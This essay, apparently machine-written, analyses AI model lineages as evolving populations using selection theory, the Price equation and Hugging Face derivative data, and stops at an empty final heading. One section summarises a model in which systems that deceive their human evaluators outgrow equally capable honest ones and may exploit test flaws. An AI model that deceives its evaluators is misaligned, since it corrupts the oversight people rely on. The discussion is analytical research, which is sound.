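# Replication and persistence in AI model lineages: what market and developer selection favours

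## Model lineages and the question of what is selected

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine how the model responds to any input. Some developers, including Anthropic, keep their models closed, which means they hold the weights on servers they control and give customers access through an app or a programming interface. Others, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The main place to find open-weight models is Hugging Face, a website that hosts model files. It held 2.96 million public model repositories in August 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the platform's own mid-year figures.

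Many of those models were made from other models, by training an existing model further, compressing it, or training a new model on its answers. A model together with its ancestors and descendants forms a lineage. Alibaba's Qwen family has well over 100,000 descendants, while most lineages have few or none. Biological evolution also depends on copying, variation and uneven success, so several writers have asked whether the market for AI models works as a kind of natural selection and, if so, what sort of model it favours. The question is difficult partly because a lineage can succeed in two ways. People may keep making new copies and descendants of it (replication), or they may keep the same model in existence or in use (persistence).

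### How one model comes from another

There are seven common routes, and they differ in what the new model gets from the old one.

| Route | What the maker does | What passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Copies the file bit for bit | All the weights, and with the same software and instructions the same behaviour |
| Quantised copy | Stores each weight with less precision, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware | Approximate weights, and most of the behaviour |
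| Fine-tune | Continues the training on new examples | The weights as a starting point; some behaviour changes |
| Adapter | Trains a small add-on file and leaves the original weights alone | The original weights whole, with an addition |
| Merge | Combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging | A blend of weights from several parents |
| Distillation | Trains one model on the outputs of another | Behaviour, without the weights |
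| New version from scratch | Trains fresh weights from a random start | Recipe, much of the data and usually the brand name |

Real models can mix these kinds of descent. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 leading open language models, lists DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which has 4.6 million downloads. DeepSeek made it by further training the weights of a Llama model, from Meta, on the outputs of its own R1 model. The weights descend from Meta's model and a good part of the behaviour from DeepSeek's, and the name refers to both. Because a model can have more than one parent, lineages form a network rather than a simple tree, and the term "descendant" is ambiguous unless one specifies the link.

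### Three conditions for natural selection

The usual test for whether a population can evolve by natural selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970). It requires that individuals vary, that the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and that parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

AI models clearly meet the first two conditions. They vary in size, skill, price and manner, and their success is very uneven. According to the Hugging Face figures in The AI Wire, 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads, while 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. Heredity is harder to establish. Each route in the table carries over some resemblance, but Lewontin required resemblance in success, and a fine-tune of a famous model can easily attract few users.

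Model lineages can meet Lewontin's conditions for selection even though people do the copying. Lewontin specified no mechanism of inheritance and wrote that cultural inheritance would work as well as genes. Selection does not require scarcity either. Two strains of bacteria growing in surplus broth are under selection if one divides faster. The conditions also do not specify why some variants do better. A model that spreads because it answers well and one that spreads because its licence is generous both meet them, provided their descendants share the advantage.

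In 1970 Lewontin described natural selection in terms of both survival and reproduction. By 1985, in a version quoted in the philosophy-of-biology chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, he wrote of variants leaving "different numbers of offspring" and no longer mentioned survival. This change matters more for models than for animals. It makes little difference for a deer, which has to survive to breed and eventually dies anyway. But a model's weights do not age, so a model can serve customers for years and leave no descendants, or leave thousands in the months before users move on to something better. Counting only offspring would classify a model that earned steadily for years as a failure if it had no descendants.

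### What gets copied and what meets the world

The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins used the term "replicator" for anything in the universe of which copies are made. Genes were his main example, but he meant the term to apply more widely. In his account, a successful replicator has three properties: longevity, fecundity (it is copied many times) and copying-fidelity (the copies are accurate).

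Weights do extremely well on fidelity, since a computer can copy a file without error, and on fecundity, since a copy costs almost nothing compared with training. Longevity is harder to compare because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) points out, Dawkins used the word in more than one sense. In 1976 he included the stability of the individual molecule; later he meant the survival of a type of gene through its line of copies. No physical gene lasts long, so a type of gene survives only through continued copying, whereas a model can survive as a single file that nobody copies or runs. Persistence for a model must therefore mean either that somebody still stores the weights, that the model is still available, or that people still use it. A closed model that its developer has withdrawn from service can persist in storage alone.

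The philosopher David Hull thought that Dawkins's concept of the replicator combined two roles, and he separated them. For Hull, a replicator passes on its structure directly when it is copied. An interactor interacts as a whole with its environment in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005) illustrates this with deer. Faster deer escape their predators and leave more fawns. The deer is the interactor, its genes are the replicators, and the lineage of deer is what evolves. Hull defined selection as a process in which the extinction and proliferation of interactors cause some replicators to last and others to disappear.

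For AI, the replicator is most naturally the weights file. The interactor is the running system, which consists of the weights, the developer's instructions, the tools it can use and the software around it. Customers use and judge the running system, but engineers then copy the weights file. A developer can change how a service behaves by rewriting the instructions while leaving the weights the same, and someone who downloads those weights won't get the change.

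Dawkins also distinguished DNA that can have an endless line of descendants, like the DNA in a chicken's egg, from DNA that is a dead end, like the DNA in its wing. When a company loads a model onto a thousand servers, it makes a thousand copies, but ordinarily no new model descends from any of them, so they are like the DNA in the wing. The master file from which engineers start the next fine-tune is like the DNA in the egg.

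Distillation fits Hull's scheme badly because the new model receives only the old one's outputs, not its structure. A successor trained from scratch fits no better. Lewontin's conditions can accommodate both cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, evolution by natural selection needs only some positive heritability, meaning that offspring tend to resemble their parents, and perfect replication is a special case of that. The weaker requirement is more suitable here because it covers every route in the table. Using it means measuring the degree of resemblance for each route, rather than taking it for granted as one could with exact copies.

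### One family, several answers

Meta's Llama family shows how much depends on the choice of what to count.

Measured by downloads, Llama is one of the most successful model families. Lambert and Brand put it at 476.0 million downloads by March 2026, second only to Alibaba's Qwen family at 942.1 million. As of May 2026, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta released in July 2024, had been downloaded 152.4 million times, more than any other model with seven to nine billion weights. The nearest Qwen model had 133.8 million downloads. However, these figures are all lifetime totals, which can't fall.

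Llama does less well when only new descendants are counted. Its share of new fine-tunes and adapters on Hugging Face peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026, when Qwen had 69%. Still, 11% is respectable for a family with few recent releases, and Lambert and Brand found that the share had stayed at around a tenth for most of the preceding year.

Another measure of use is the amount of text that models process, counted in tokens, or fragments of words. On OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, Llama's share of open-model tokens fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero in August. OpenRouter's data cover only the ten busiest open models each month, so the zero means that no Llama model made the list. The family's cumulative downloads rose throughout the same period.

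There is no public count of running instances. Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests the model file. A company that downloads a small model once and runs it on its own machines for a year adds one to the total, while an automated test that downloads the same model every hour adds several thousand in that year. Lambert and Brand acknowledge both distortions but argue that the available measures of use still correlate strongly across the whole field. That may well be right for the field, but the correlation did not hold for Llama in 2025.

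Brand names are the least reliable unit. Meta's newer models are named Muse, beginning with a closed line that was updated in July 2026 (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*). *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) describes the October release of an open-weight model, Muse Spark Open. A count by name leaves the Muse models out of the Llama line, even if they share data or methods with it, and may either include or exclude DeepSeek's Llama-based model. A single name can also cover many models. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that "Qwen" includes more than 460 open models and, by Alibaba's count, over 300,000 derivatives. The trade-promotion body CCPIT puts the number on Hugging Face alone at 151,448, which is 4.7 times the number of Llama repositories. Researchers also differ over what counts as a derivative. Lambert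 and Brand exclude models with five or fewer lifetime downloads, as well as the numerous re-uploads in formats meant for running models on personal computers.

Llama was growing, shrinking or gone in 2025, depending on the unit of selection. Readers can check a claim that selection favours some kind of model only if they know which unit it refers to.

### Training a model and choosing among models

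During training, an algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the weights of a single model to reduce its error on the training examples. People often describe this as a selection process, which causes confusion because no population of models competes or leaves offspring.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats training as the counterpart of an organism's development. The units of selection are finished models and their lineages, which people copy, modify, deploy, keep, distil or abandon. The Price equation, the general accounting rule for evolutionary change, makes sense only at that level. Fine-tuning produces a descendant by training a parent model further. On this view, the extra training is part of the offspring's development, and selection occurs when people decide which parent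 to start from and which results to keep.

The two processes also reward different things. Basic training rewards predicting the next token, while a lineage continues because of its record on benchmarks, in deployment and with users. Dalla Riva shows that a model can be perfect at next-token prediction and still fall short for users, because some distinctions they care about, such as whether a long proof is valid, barely affect the statistics of the next word. Developers respond with further training aimed at what users and benchmarks reward. Models may therefore come to suit the market through their developers' deliberate changes, which would explain the fit without selection between lineages.

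The same paper tests its selection theory on populations of tiny models. Its laboratory materials include *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto* in several languages. Better-performing models were more likely to become parents, and selection weakly but persistently reduced the average error over the generations. Dalla Riva does not claim that the commercial market works this way, and considers the assumptions more plausible in the laboratory. Those assumptions fail badly if the demands on models change quickly, if a model's success depends heavily on which rivals are present, or if engineers change the goal itself instead of only reaching it faster, and all three conditions seem to fit the AI industry well.

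The paper's argument depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that a single probability can cover copying, retaining, fine-tuning and distilling a lineage, and that this probability rises with the lineage's success in deployment. This simplifies the mathematics but hides whether a lineage succeeds because people copy it or because they keep it, and the Llama figures suggest that the two can move in opposite directions. The second assumption is that success depends on performance alone. Yet Rai connects Qwen's spread with models that are relatively cheap and easy to adapt, and with Alibaba's ability to distribute them through its own cloud platform. Buyers and developers who choose models for these reasons may hardly be choosing behaviour at all.

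## The arithmetic that separates copying from lasting

It takes very little mathematics to split Dalla Riva's single probability of continuation into one part for copying and another for lasting. Suppose some models share a trait, such as asking for clarification before they start a long task. Over one period, say three months, a model with the trait stays in use with probability s. In the same period developers make b new models from it on average, and a share m of those descendants lack the trait. For each model that has the trait now, the expected number one period later is

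s + b(1 − m)

The trait spreads when this growth factor is above 1 and dwindles when it is below 1. Only the copying term contains m, because a model that stays in use keeps its weights and therefore the trait.

A lineage can succeed through models that stay in use for a long time but leave few descendants (type A), or through models that soon fall out of use but leave many (type B).

| | A | B |
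|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in use for another period (s) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| New descendants per period (b) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Growth factor with perfect copying | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Growth factor when 30% of descendants lose the trait | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| Loss at which the trait stops growing | 50% | 11% |

With perfect copying, 100 models of either type become about 259 after ten periods. If 30% of descendants lose the trait, 100 models of type A still grow to 148, while 100 of type B shrink to 16. Poor fidelity favours lasting because copying errors reduce only the growth that comes from copying, which is most of B's growth and little of A's.

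Counting descendants alone would be misleading even with perfect copying. On average, an A model stays in use for ten periods and leaves two descendants, while a B model stays for 1.25 periods and leaves 1.125. Both lineages grow at the same rate, even though A leaves almost twice as many descendants, because B's descendants arrive sooner and start leaving descendants of their own.

The values of s and b depend on the length of the period and on what counts as survival. A model with a 0.9 chance of surviving each month has only a 0.28 chance of surviving a year. If survival means that somebody still stores the weights, s may be close to 1 for models that nobody has run in years. The formula leaves out developers who deliberately add the trait to lineages that lacked it. This directed variation can spread a trait even if its existing carriers neither last nor leave descendants.

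In biological terms, s and b are both components of fitness, the expected contribution to the next period's population. The market selects traits that raise s or b, so it is slightly wrong to ask whether it selects replication or persistence, as though these were themselves traits of a model. A permissive licence might raise b by making fine-tuning easier, and difficulty switching to a rival might raise s. A low running cost could raise both.

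### The Price equation, term by term

The Price equation does the same accounting for a whole population, including traits that come in degrees. Let z be a model's score on the trait, and let w be the number of models it contributes to the next period, counting itself if it is still in use. In one period the average score changes by

Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × d) / w̄

where w̄ is the average of w, and d is the average difference in score between a model and the models it contributes. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives an equivalent form and calls the two parts the selection term and the mutation term. The first is a covariance. It is positive when models that score high on the trait also contribute more to the next period. The second is an average over all contributions and captures change in transmission. It is negative if descendants tend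 to have less of the trait than their parents, even when selection is absent.

Harris's version has no survivors, since each generation replaces the one before. For AI models, a survivor counts as a contribution of one that doesn't differ from the original. Then w = s + b, where s is now 1 or 0 for each model and b is its actual number of descendants. Covariances add, so the selection term splits:

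Cov(w, z) = Cov(s, z) + Cov(b, z)

The first part measures how strongly the trait is associated with staying in use, and the second measures how strongly it is associated with being copied. Both have the same units, so a researcher can compare them directly. This would require trait scores for the models and their descendants, a record of which models were still in use one period later, and a count of the descendants each model gained in that time.

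Suppose that half the models in a population have the trait and behave like type A, while the rest lack it and behave like type B. The covariance of the trait with survival is 0.175 and its covariance with copying is −0.175. These cancel, so an analyst who looked only at total fitness would conclude that selection was not acting on the trait, when two strong pressures were acting on it in opposite directions. If 30% of the carriers' descendants lose the trait, the transmission term lowers the trait's share from 50% to 47.3%. If the carriers are the B models instead, the selection term is again zero, but the trait's share falls to 37.7% in one period because much more of the carriers' contribution comes from copying.

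A trait can covary with survival without causing it. A polite manner, for example, might covary with survival only because the polite models in the sample are also cheap. The split between copying and lasting shows how a trait succeeds, but not whether the trait is responsible for that success.

If the trait is fitness itself and nothing mutates, the second term is zero and the first becomes the variance of fitness divided by mean fitness. A variance can't be negative, so average fitness never falls. This is Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, and Harris stresses that it guarantees little once offspring differ from their parents. Most mutations in organisms are harmful, and a population can settle well below the best available fitness.

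The best-known consequence goes by the name "survival of the flattest". Picture fitness as a landscape with a tall, narrow peak and a lower, broader one. Offspring born on the narrow peak soon slide off it through mutation, while those born on the broad one mostly land on ground that is nearly as good. In Harris's version, with bell-shaped peaks, a population's long-run growth factor is the height of its peak multiplied by

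[2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

where d here is the number of dimensions in which organisms can vary, and ν compares the spread of mutations with the width of the peak (as the ratio of their squares). In two dimensions, a peak of height 2 with ν = 1 gives a growth factor of 0.76. A peak of height 1 with ν = 0.01 gives 0.90, so the lower peak wins. Harris notes that experiments with evolving viruses have confirmed the effect.

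The counterpart among open-weight models would be one that keeps its abilities when people compress and fine-tune it, and so leaves more useful descendants than a slightly better model that these changes easily degrade. The formula itself doesn't carry over, because it assumes undirected mutation and engineers don't change models at random.

### Selection by persistence

The split in the Price equation gives survival and copying equal weight. Most evolutionary theory has paid less attention to survival, and the main exceptions came from natural cases that fit the theory poorly. Pando, a grove of quaking aspen, is a single clone covering about 40 hectares. Its stems die and new ones rise from the same roots, so the grove shifts towards better soil over thousands of years without producing a second grove. Ecosystems also change and last without having offspring in any ordinary sense. In *Ecosystem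 Evolution is About Variation and Persistence, not Populations and Reproduction* (2014), the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard argues that models built on variation and persistence can fully accommodate communities and ecosystems, while those built on populations and reproduction cannot.

The biologist Ford Doolittle made the case with a thought experiment about a population of potentially immortal things that neither reproduce nor compete. Now and then, one of them changes by chance in a way that makes it more likely to survive. After a long time, such changes will be common among the things that remain. In *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere*, Hermida and Okasha (2025) criticise the larger theory that Doolittle built on this idea but accept the thought experiment as a real case of natural selection.

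Doolittle and Andrew Inkpen then extended the idea to patterns, under the slogan "It's the song, not the singer". The song is a pattern such as the nitrogen cycle, which has lasted for about 2.7 billion years. The singers are the microbes that carry out its steps, and very different species have replaced many of them. The cycle has no offspring, but according to *Persistence selection between simulated biogeochemical cycle variants* (2025), it lasts by recruitment, supplying nutrients to suitable organisms that keep regenerating it. That continual "re-production" gives the interaction something like a fitness of its own.

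This may be the best available description of a successor trained from scratch. A commercial assistant can keep a recognisable manner for years while its developer repeatedly replaces the weights behind it. The weights would be the singers, and the song would be the manner and the customers and training methods that sustain it. But Hermida and Okasha point out that it is hard to tell whether two cycles are rival variants or cooperating parts of one system, and brand names for models raise the same problem.

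In *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*, Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023) make a more ambitious proposal that extends selection to stars and minerals. They distinguish three sources of selection. The first is static persistence, in which something stable endures, such as a mineral that formed deep in the Earth and remains intact at the surface. The second is dynamic persistence, in which a process lasts but needs a continuing supply of energy, as a star or a living cell does. The third is novelty generation, since a system that keeps developing new functions may develop new ways to persist.

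The first two correspond to two ways a model can last. Weights on a disk persist statically and cost very little to keep. A model in service persists dynamically, and it stops once nobody pays for the electricity and chips. A trait that helps with one need not help with the other. A small model is easy to store, for instance, but customers may have no use for it.

Wong and colleagues also propose a law that a system's functional information increases when selection for some function acts on many different configurations of the system. They measure functional information in bits as −log₂ F, where F is the fraction of all possible configurations that perform the function at or above a given level. If one configuration in 1,024 does so, the functional information is 10 bits. The law is hard to apply to complicated systems because computing F requires knowing how well every possible configuration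 performs. They acknowledge that this is not currently feasible for most systems of interest, and nobody could do it for language models, which have billions of weights.

Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, adopt a more modest version of the idea. They regard selection for function as a way of describing systems whose lineages are hard to trace, and deny that it is a new evolutionary process. They write that Darwinian fitness has always included both survival and reproduction. This version is easier to defend. It also suits AI models, because most have traceable ancestors and the ordinary accounting with s and b can be used for them.

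### Whether lasting can build anything new

If nobody makes descendants, b is 0 and the growth factor is s, which cannot exceed 1. A trait can then gain a larger share of the population only because the alternatives disappear faster. The biologist Leigh Van Valen's example was granite. As it weathers, the feldspar and mica turn to clay while the quartz grains survive and wash down to the shore, which is why most beaches consist largely of quartz. Selection has changed the proportions of the minerals without making any grain harder.

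For this reason the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". The evolution of complex organs shows the difference. When a useful mutation spreads through reproduction, thousands of individuals come to carry it, and the next useful mutation can occur in any of them. Among things that only survive, each improvement stays in the individual where it arose, so later improvements can add to it only if they occur in that same individual.

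Bourrat (2013), in *From survivors to replicators*, tested what reproduction and heredity each add, using a series of simulations:

- Bourrat began with 5,000 individuals that could only survive, each with a fixed survival rate between 0 and 0.99 per step. They soon died out.
- One individual then received the ability to produce offspring, without passing that ability on. The population lasted about 700 steps and died out too.
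- When up to a fifth of such an individual's offspring could inherit the ability to reproduce, the population recovered and held steady. But offspring drew their survival rates at random, and the best survivors never made up more than about 5% of the population.
- Once offspring also inherited their parents' survival rate, the best survivors rapidly took over.

In a further simulation, the accuracy of inheritance could also evolve. For about 130,000 steps, the average survival rate rose only from 0.5 to 0.575. Then inheritance became almost perfect, and the average rose quickly to the maximum. Bourrat concludes that selection among survivors and selection among reproducers are one process, and that faithful reproduction can evolve from the simpler case. But the results also support much of Godfrey-Smith's complaint, and Bourrat accepts that complex adaptations are nearly impossible among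 entities that only survive, without extraordinary luck or an enormous population.

The newest reply involves neither reproduction nor a population. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, uses a combination lock with 23 letter wheels. At one random combination per second, finding the right one would take about 10²⁵ years. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, it takes about ten minutes. There is only one lock and it has no offspring, so the whole gain comes from keeping partial successes. Having many locks is no substitute, since without keeping partial successes, a billion locks making a billion random tries each would find a sequence of only about 12 letters.

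Arthur gives three conditions for this kind of cumulative selection. An entity's features must vary at random, some of its states must last longer than others, and the variation must stay below an error threshold, beyond which the entity loses its gains as fast as it makes them. Granite fails the first condition, so selection can only sort what is already there, as a sieve does, and a series of increasingly fine sieves does no more than the finest one alone.

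Thomas and colleagues say that selection by persistence has no threshold in the strict sense. Something that merely lasts makes no copies, so it suffers no copying errors. This is compatible with the earlier claim about the threshold, which concerns step-by-step improvement, where earlier steps have to be kept. Thomas and colleagues agree on that larger point, and write that persistence cannot support cumulative change unless something keeps supplying new variation.

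On Arthur's conditions, a market in which developers release models, never alter them and eventually withdraw some is a sieve. Withdrawals can change the average behaviour of the models people use, but they cannot produce new traits, which have to come from descendants or from updates to existing models. High persistence therefore preserves a trait well but cannot, by itself, develop it further.

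Arthur counts the training of one neural network as cumulative selection on its weights, whereas Dalla Riva treats training as an organism's development. Hermida and Okasha distinguish changes in individuals from changes in which individuals are present, and count only the second as Darwinian. For example, every child in a class might be good at music because the school trained each of them, or because it admitted only children who had passed a music exam. Only the exam is a case of selection. By that standard, repeated updates to one model are not natural selection, because they change a single individual.

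It is also hard to tell selection from luck with a single entity. Hermida and Okasha compare the problem to tossing a biased coin once. If it lands heads, one toss is not enough to tell whether the bias was the reason. Similarly, if one famous model has stayed in use for years, that is weak evidence that its character kept it there. Telling selection from luck requires comparing many models with and without the trait.

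### When models design their successors

In all these theories, variation arises by chance or comes from outside. Harris considers AI systems that design their own successors, so a single generation can bring a complete redesign. Harris replaces the landscape of peaks with an infinite tree of programs. Each program branches to the successors it might propose and determines the probability of each. A lineage never returns to an earlier program. Humans determine fitness, which in this model is the amount of computing power they allot to a program's descendants.

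This arrangement doesn't guarantee that fitness will rise. If the tree has no forks and every program proposes a less fit one, the population's fitness falls, possibly to zero, because selection has no alternatives to favour. Even in a tree with forks, a program's immediate fitness can be a poor guide to its long-term growth. One unit of a program with a fitness of 3 whose descendants all have a fitness of 1 becomes 3 units after ten generations, while one unit of a program with a fitness of 1 whose descendants all have a fitness of 2 becomes 512.

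Harris captures this difference with the lineage exponent, which is a lineage's long-run growth factor per generation. If one unit of a program has a total quantity Z of descendants after t generations, the exponent is the limit of the t-th root of Z as t grows. In the example the exponents are 1 and 2. For some trees this limit doesn't exist, and Harris uses upper and lower limits instead. A descendant's exponent can't exceed its ancestor's, because the ancestor's total includes everything the descendant produces. When all the exponents exist, any branch whose exponent is lower than the original program's eventually shrinks to a negligible share of the population, however well it does at first.

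In one of Harris's examples, each program has two equally likely successors, one slightly fitter than itself and one slightly less fit, and the step size halves with every generation. Fitness starts at 1 and can approach 2. Only the line that takes the fitter branch every time keeps an exponent of 2. Taking the less fit branch once is enough to doom a line, even if it takes the fitter branch every time afterward.

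Harris then looks for conditions under which fitness does improve. If every program has at least some fixed probability, η, of proposing a successor no less fit than itself, long-run growth is at least η times the highest reachable fitness, but average fitness may oscillate forever. A stronger condition, "η-locking", requires every program to have at least probability η of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more copies like itself. Under this condition, if reachable fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges to that limit and locked copies take over almost the whole population.

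The reason is the same one that favoured A over B. Let η be 0.1 and the highest reachable fitness 2. At least a tenth of the unlocked programs' offspring become locked in each generation, so the unlocked population grows by a factor of at most 1.8. A locked line near the limit keeps all its offspring and grows by a factor of almost 2. Over fifty generations, it gains nearly 200-fold relative to the unlocked population. Harris's model has no term for survival, but locking has much of the same effect because it preserves a good design exactly while other lines change. A developer who keeps an old model's weights, and can return to them when a new model disappoints, has something similar.

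A program can have high fitness without being useful to people. Harris shows that, under locking and with a limit on fitness, expected usefulness converges to the level found at the highest fitness, provided that average usefulness is bounded and varies smoothly with fitness. If one bad program can cause a catastrophe, this condition fails, and a population of almost entirely excellent programs may still have a terrible expected outcome. Without a limit on fitness, this convergence can also fail, because ever fitter designs may keep overtaking the earlier locked lines while a large share of their own offspring are worthless.

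The result most directly relevant to safety concerns deception. Harris supposes that an AI's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its ability to deceive the people who evaluate it, and that the two are inherited independently. Under locking and a limit on fitness, the population then evolves towards the maximum of both. If capability can contribute at most 1.5 and deception at most 0.5, the maximum fitness is 2. Perfectly capable, perfectly honest systems reach only 1.5, so equally capable deceptive systems will outgrow them.

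The proof is sound for that model, but it depends heavily on the sum, which rules out the possibility that deception makes a system less capable or that evaluators who catch a deceptive system cut off its resources. Either would make honesty advantageous in some cases. Harris proposes allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks, without human judgement. Systems might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing from misleading a person. The drawback is that only people can judge many of the qualities they want in a model.

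The programs in Harris's model also do not communicate, form alliances or adjust their designs to what rivals are doing, and the tree cannot represent merged models. The model probably differs most from present practice in assuming that programs alone determine what their successors are like. Human engineers still set many of the goals for each new AI model, and they can remove a trait from the next generation even while it is helping the current one to spread.

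## Fine-tunes, quantised copies and adapters

Estimating b and m for real models requires knowing which models came from which. For open-weight models, the main evidence is what developers declare about their own uploads. Someone who uploads a model to Hugging Face can tag it with its parent and the kind of change, such as fine-tuning, quantising, adding an adapter or merging.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) built family trees from these tags. They downloaded the records of every public model on the site, 1.86 million at the time, and drew a link from each declared parent to its child. A model with no declared parent is the root of its own tree. Different sizes of one release, such as the 0.5-billion-weight and 1.8-billion-weight versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, therefore count as separate families.

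### Family resemblance in the metadata

The paper uses terms from genetics, but its "DNA" is metadata, a short structured text that gives a model's name, task, licence, languages, software library and so on. Laufer and colleagues did not compare weights or test how any model behaves. They call two models genetically similar when their descriptions use similar terms. If a developer trained a model to stop refusing dangerous requests but left most of its description unchanged, the two versions would look nearly identical by this measure. A fine-tune that behaves just like its parent would look only distantly related if its developer left most of the fields blank.

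The main measure turns each model's description into a list of numbers, one per term. The number is higher if the term occurs often in that description and lower if it also occurs in many other models' descriptions. The similarity of two models is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the terms occur in the same proportions and 0 when the descriptions have no terms in common. Five other measures gave the same overall pattern. Three of them used model cards, the documentation pages that accompany many models.

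This comparison covered only the 191,072 fine-tuning links. Members of the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did, and resemblance generally fell with the number of generations between two models. But siblings, meaning fine-tunes of the same parent, were more like each other than like the parent. Random mutation would produce the opposite, because two sets of changes separate siblings and only one separates a child from its parent.

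The paper's explanation is that changes are frequent and mostly go the same way. Even if every change goes the same way, siblings resemble each other more than their parent only in traits that most children change. Suppose each child changes a trait with probability m, independently of its siblings and always to the same new value. A child matches its parent with probability 1 − m. Two siblings match if both have changed or neither has, which has probability (1 − m)² + m². This is larger than 1 − m only when m is above one half.

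Few of the traits that matter to users seem to change that often. Licences change in about 15% of cases, so licence changes can't explain the result unless the rate differs greatly between families. But some metadata changes in almost every child. For example, sibling fine-tunes share a tag that names their parent, which the parent itself doesn't have. Training software also fills in standard text. Some of the resemblance between siblings may therefore come from how people and programs fill in metadata, so it is not evidence that fine-tuned models converge in behaviour.

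### Licences, languages and documentation

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models in 320,065 cases and found that the licence changed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. For each pair of the twenty most common licences, they then checked which way developers switched more often. A single ordering of the twenty matches the more common direction for 94% of pairs, and the direction of 84% of individual changes. If developers switched at random, any given ordering would match only about half.

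Restrictive licences, such as those for Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama models, come early in the ordering, and permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 come later. The Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on the agreement too, yet developers who switch away from it most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which lack that condition. Laufer and colleagues conclude that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Some developers may also have picked a familiar licence from the menu without reading the original one.

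A model's declared task, such as translation or text classification, changes even more often, in 23% of cases, and 95% of those changes follow a single ordering.

The languages that models list drift towards English with fine-tuning. Large base models tend to list many languages, while their fine-tunes list one or a few, most often including English. Over 75% of the models that list any language include English, compared with 4.4% for Chinese. The researchers found no comparable drift towards Chinese, even though Chinese companies were releasing a growing number of models. These are again declared languages, and a fine-tune labelled as English may still answer well in French because it starts from its parent's weights.

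A parent's model card is on average about twice as long as its child's, a difference of roughly 5,000 characters. About 30% of derivatives have cards with a phrase such as "automatically generated". The phrase appears in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters but not in those of merges or quantised copies, which suggests that fine-tuning software inserts it. If so, a few programmers who wrote a template changed the documentation of tens of thousands of models.

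All of these changes happen between parent and child, so they belong to the transmission term of the Price equation, not the selection term. Suppose half of all models have restrictive licences and half have permissive ones. In each generation, 15% of the restrictively licensed models' children switch to permissive licences, and none switch back. If every model leaves the same number of children and each generation replaces the last, the permissive share rises from 50% to 78% in five generations without any selection. Laufer and colleagues attribute the trends to "environmental pressures", which is reasonable if the phrase refers to what developers want. But the trends don't show that permissively licensed models leave more descendants. Testing that would require counting the children of models under each licence and allowing for differences in quality, size and age.

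### Which descendants have descendants

One of the paper's trees, for IBM's language model Granite 3.1, has 147 members across five generations. IBM's original has eighteen children, of which five are fine-tunes and thirteen are quantised copies. Only two of the eighteen have children, and both are fine-tunes. The other 128 models all descend from those two.

Laufer and colleagues found the same tendency across the site. Quantised copies and adapters are far less likely than fine-tunes to have descendants, so the researchers left them out of the comparison of relatives. Quantised copies probably have few descendants because developers who want to train a model further usually prefer the full-precision original. Like the DNA in Dawkins's chicken wing, most quantised copies are not passed on to later generations.

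Most fine-tunes have no fine-tuned descendants either. The paper counts 40,922 chains of two fine-tuning steps and 10,965 chains of three. If each model has one parent, every such chain ends in a different model, so about 21% of the recorded fine-tunes came from another fine-tune and about 6% are at least three steps from the original model. The other 79% are first-generation fine-tunes. A few lines reach nearly forty generations. Fine-tunes are also heavily concentrated under certain parents. The data contain about 120 million pairs of fine-tunes that share a parent, so the average fine-tune has some 1,250 siblings.

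A model can therefore have many derivatives that leave no descendants of their own. One model might leave two fine-tunes, each of which will leave two more, while another leaves two equally fertile fine-tunes and 98 quantised copies. The second has fifty times as many children, but both lineages have the same long-run growth factor because the quantised copies add nothing after the first generation. A good estimate of b would weight each descendant by the number of descendants it is expected to leave, and would allow for the family's age. The ten largest families grew slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off, so a rate measured in a family's fastest months will overstate its later growth.

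Quantised copies can still produce new models when someone prepares them for further training. Unsloth, a community account, publishes quantised and ready-to-train versions of popular models. According to Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, Unsloth is the third-largest source of derivatives on the site, after Qwen and Google, and many of its versions extend the Qwen family. A developer who fine-tunes one of these may name Unsloth as the parent, although Alibaba trained the original model.

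Chip makers publish many adapted copies of models. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news summary of the same report, most American open models with over 100 billion weights released in the first seven months of 2026 were Chinese models that developers had fine-tuned, quantised, converted to another format or fitted to particular hardware. AMD uploaded many converted models of this size but no original base model. Hugging Face regards many of the releases from AMD and Nvidia as demonstrations of their chips.

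An adapter is useless without the weights of its parent model, so each adapter in use gives somebody a reason to keep those weights. A fine-tune, by contrast, is a complete model that works even if its parent disappears.

### Counting derivatives

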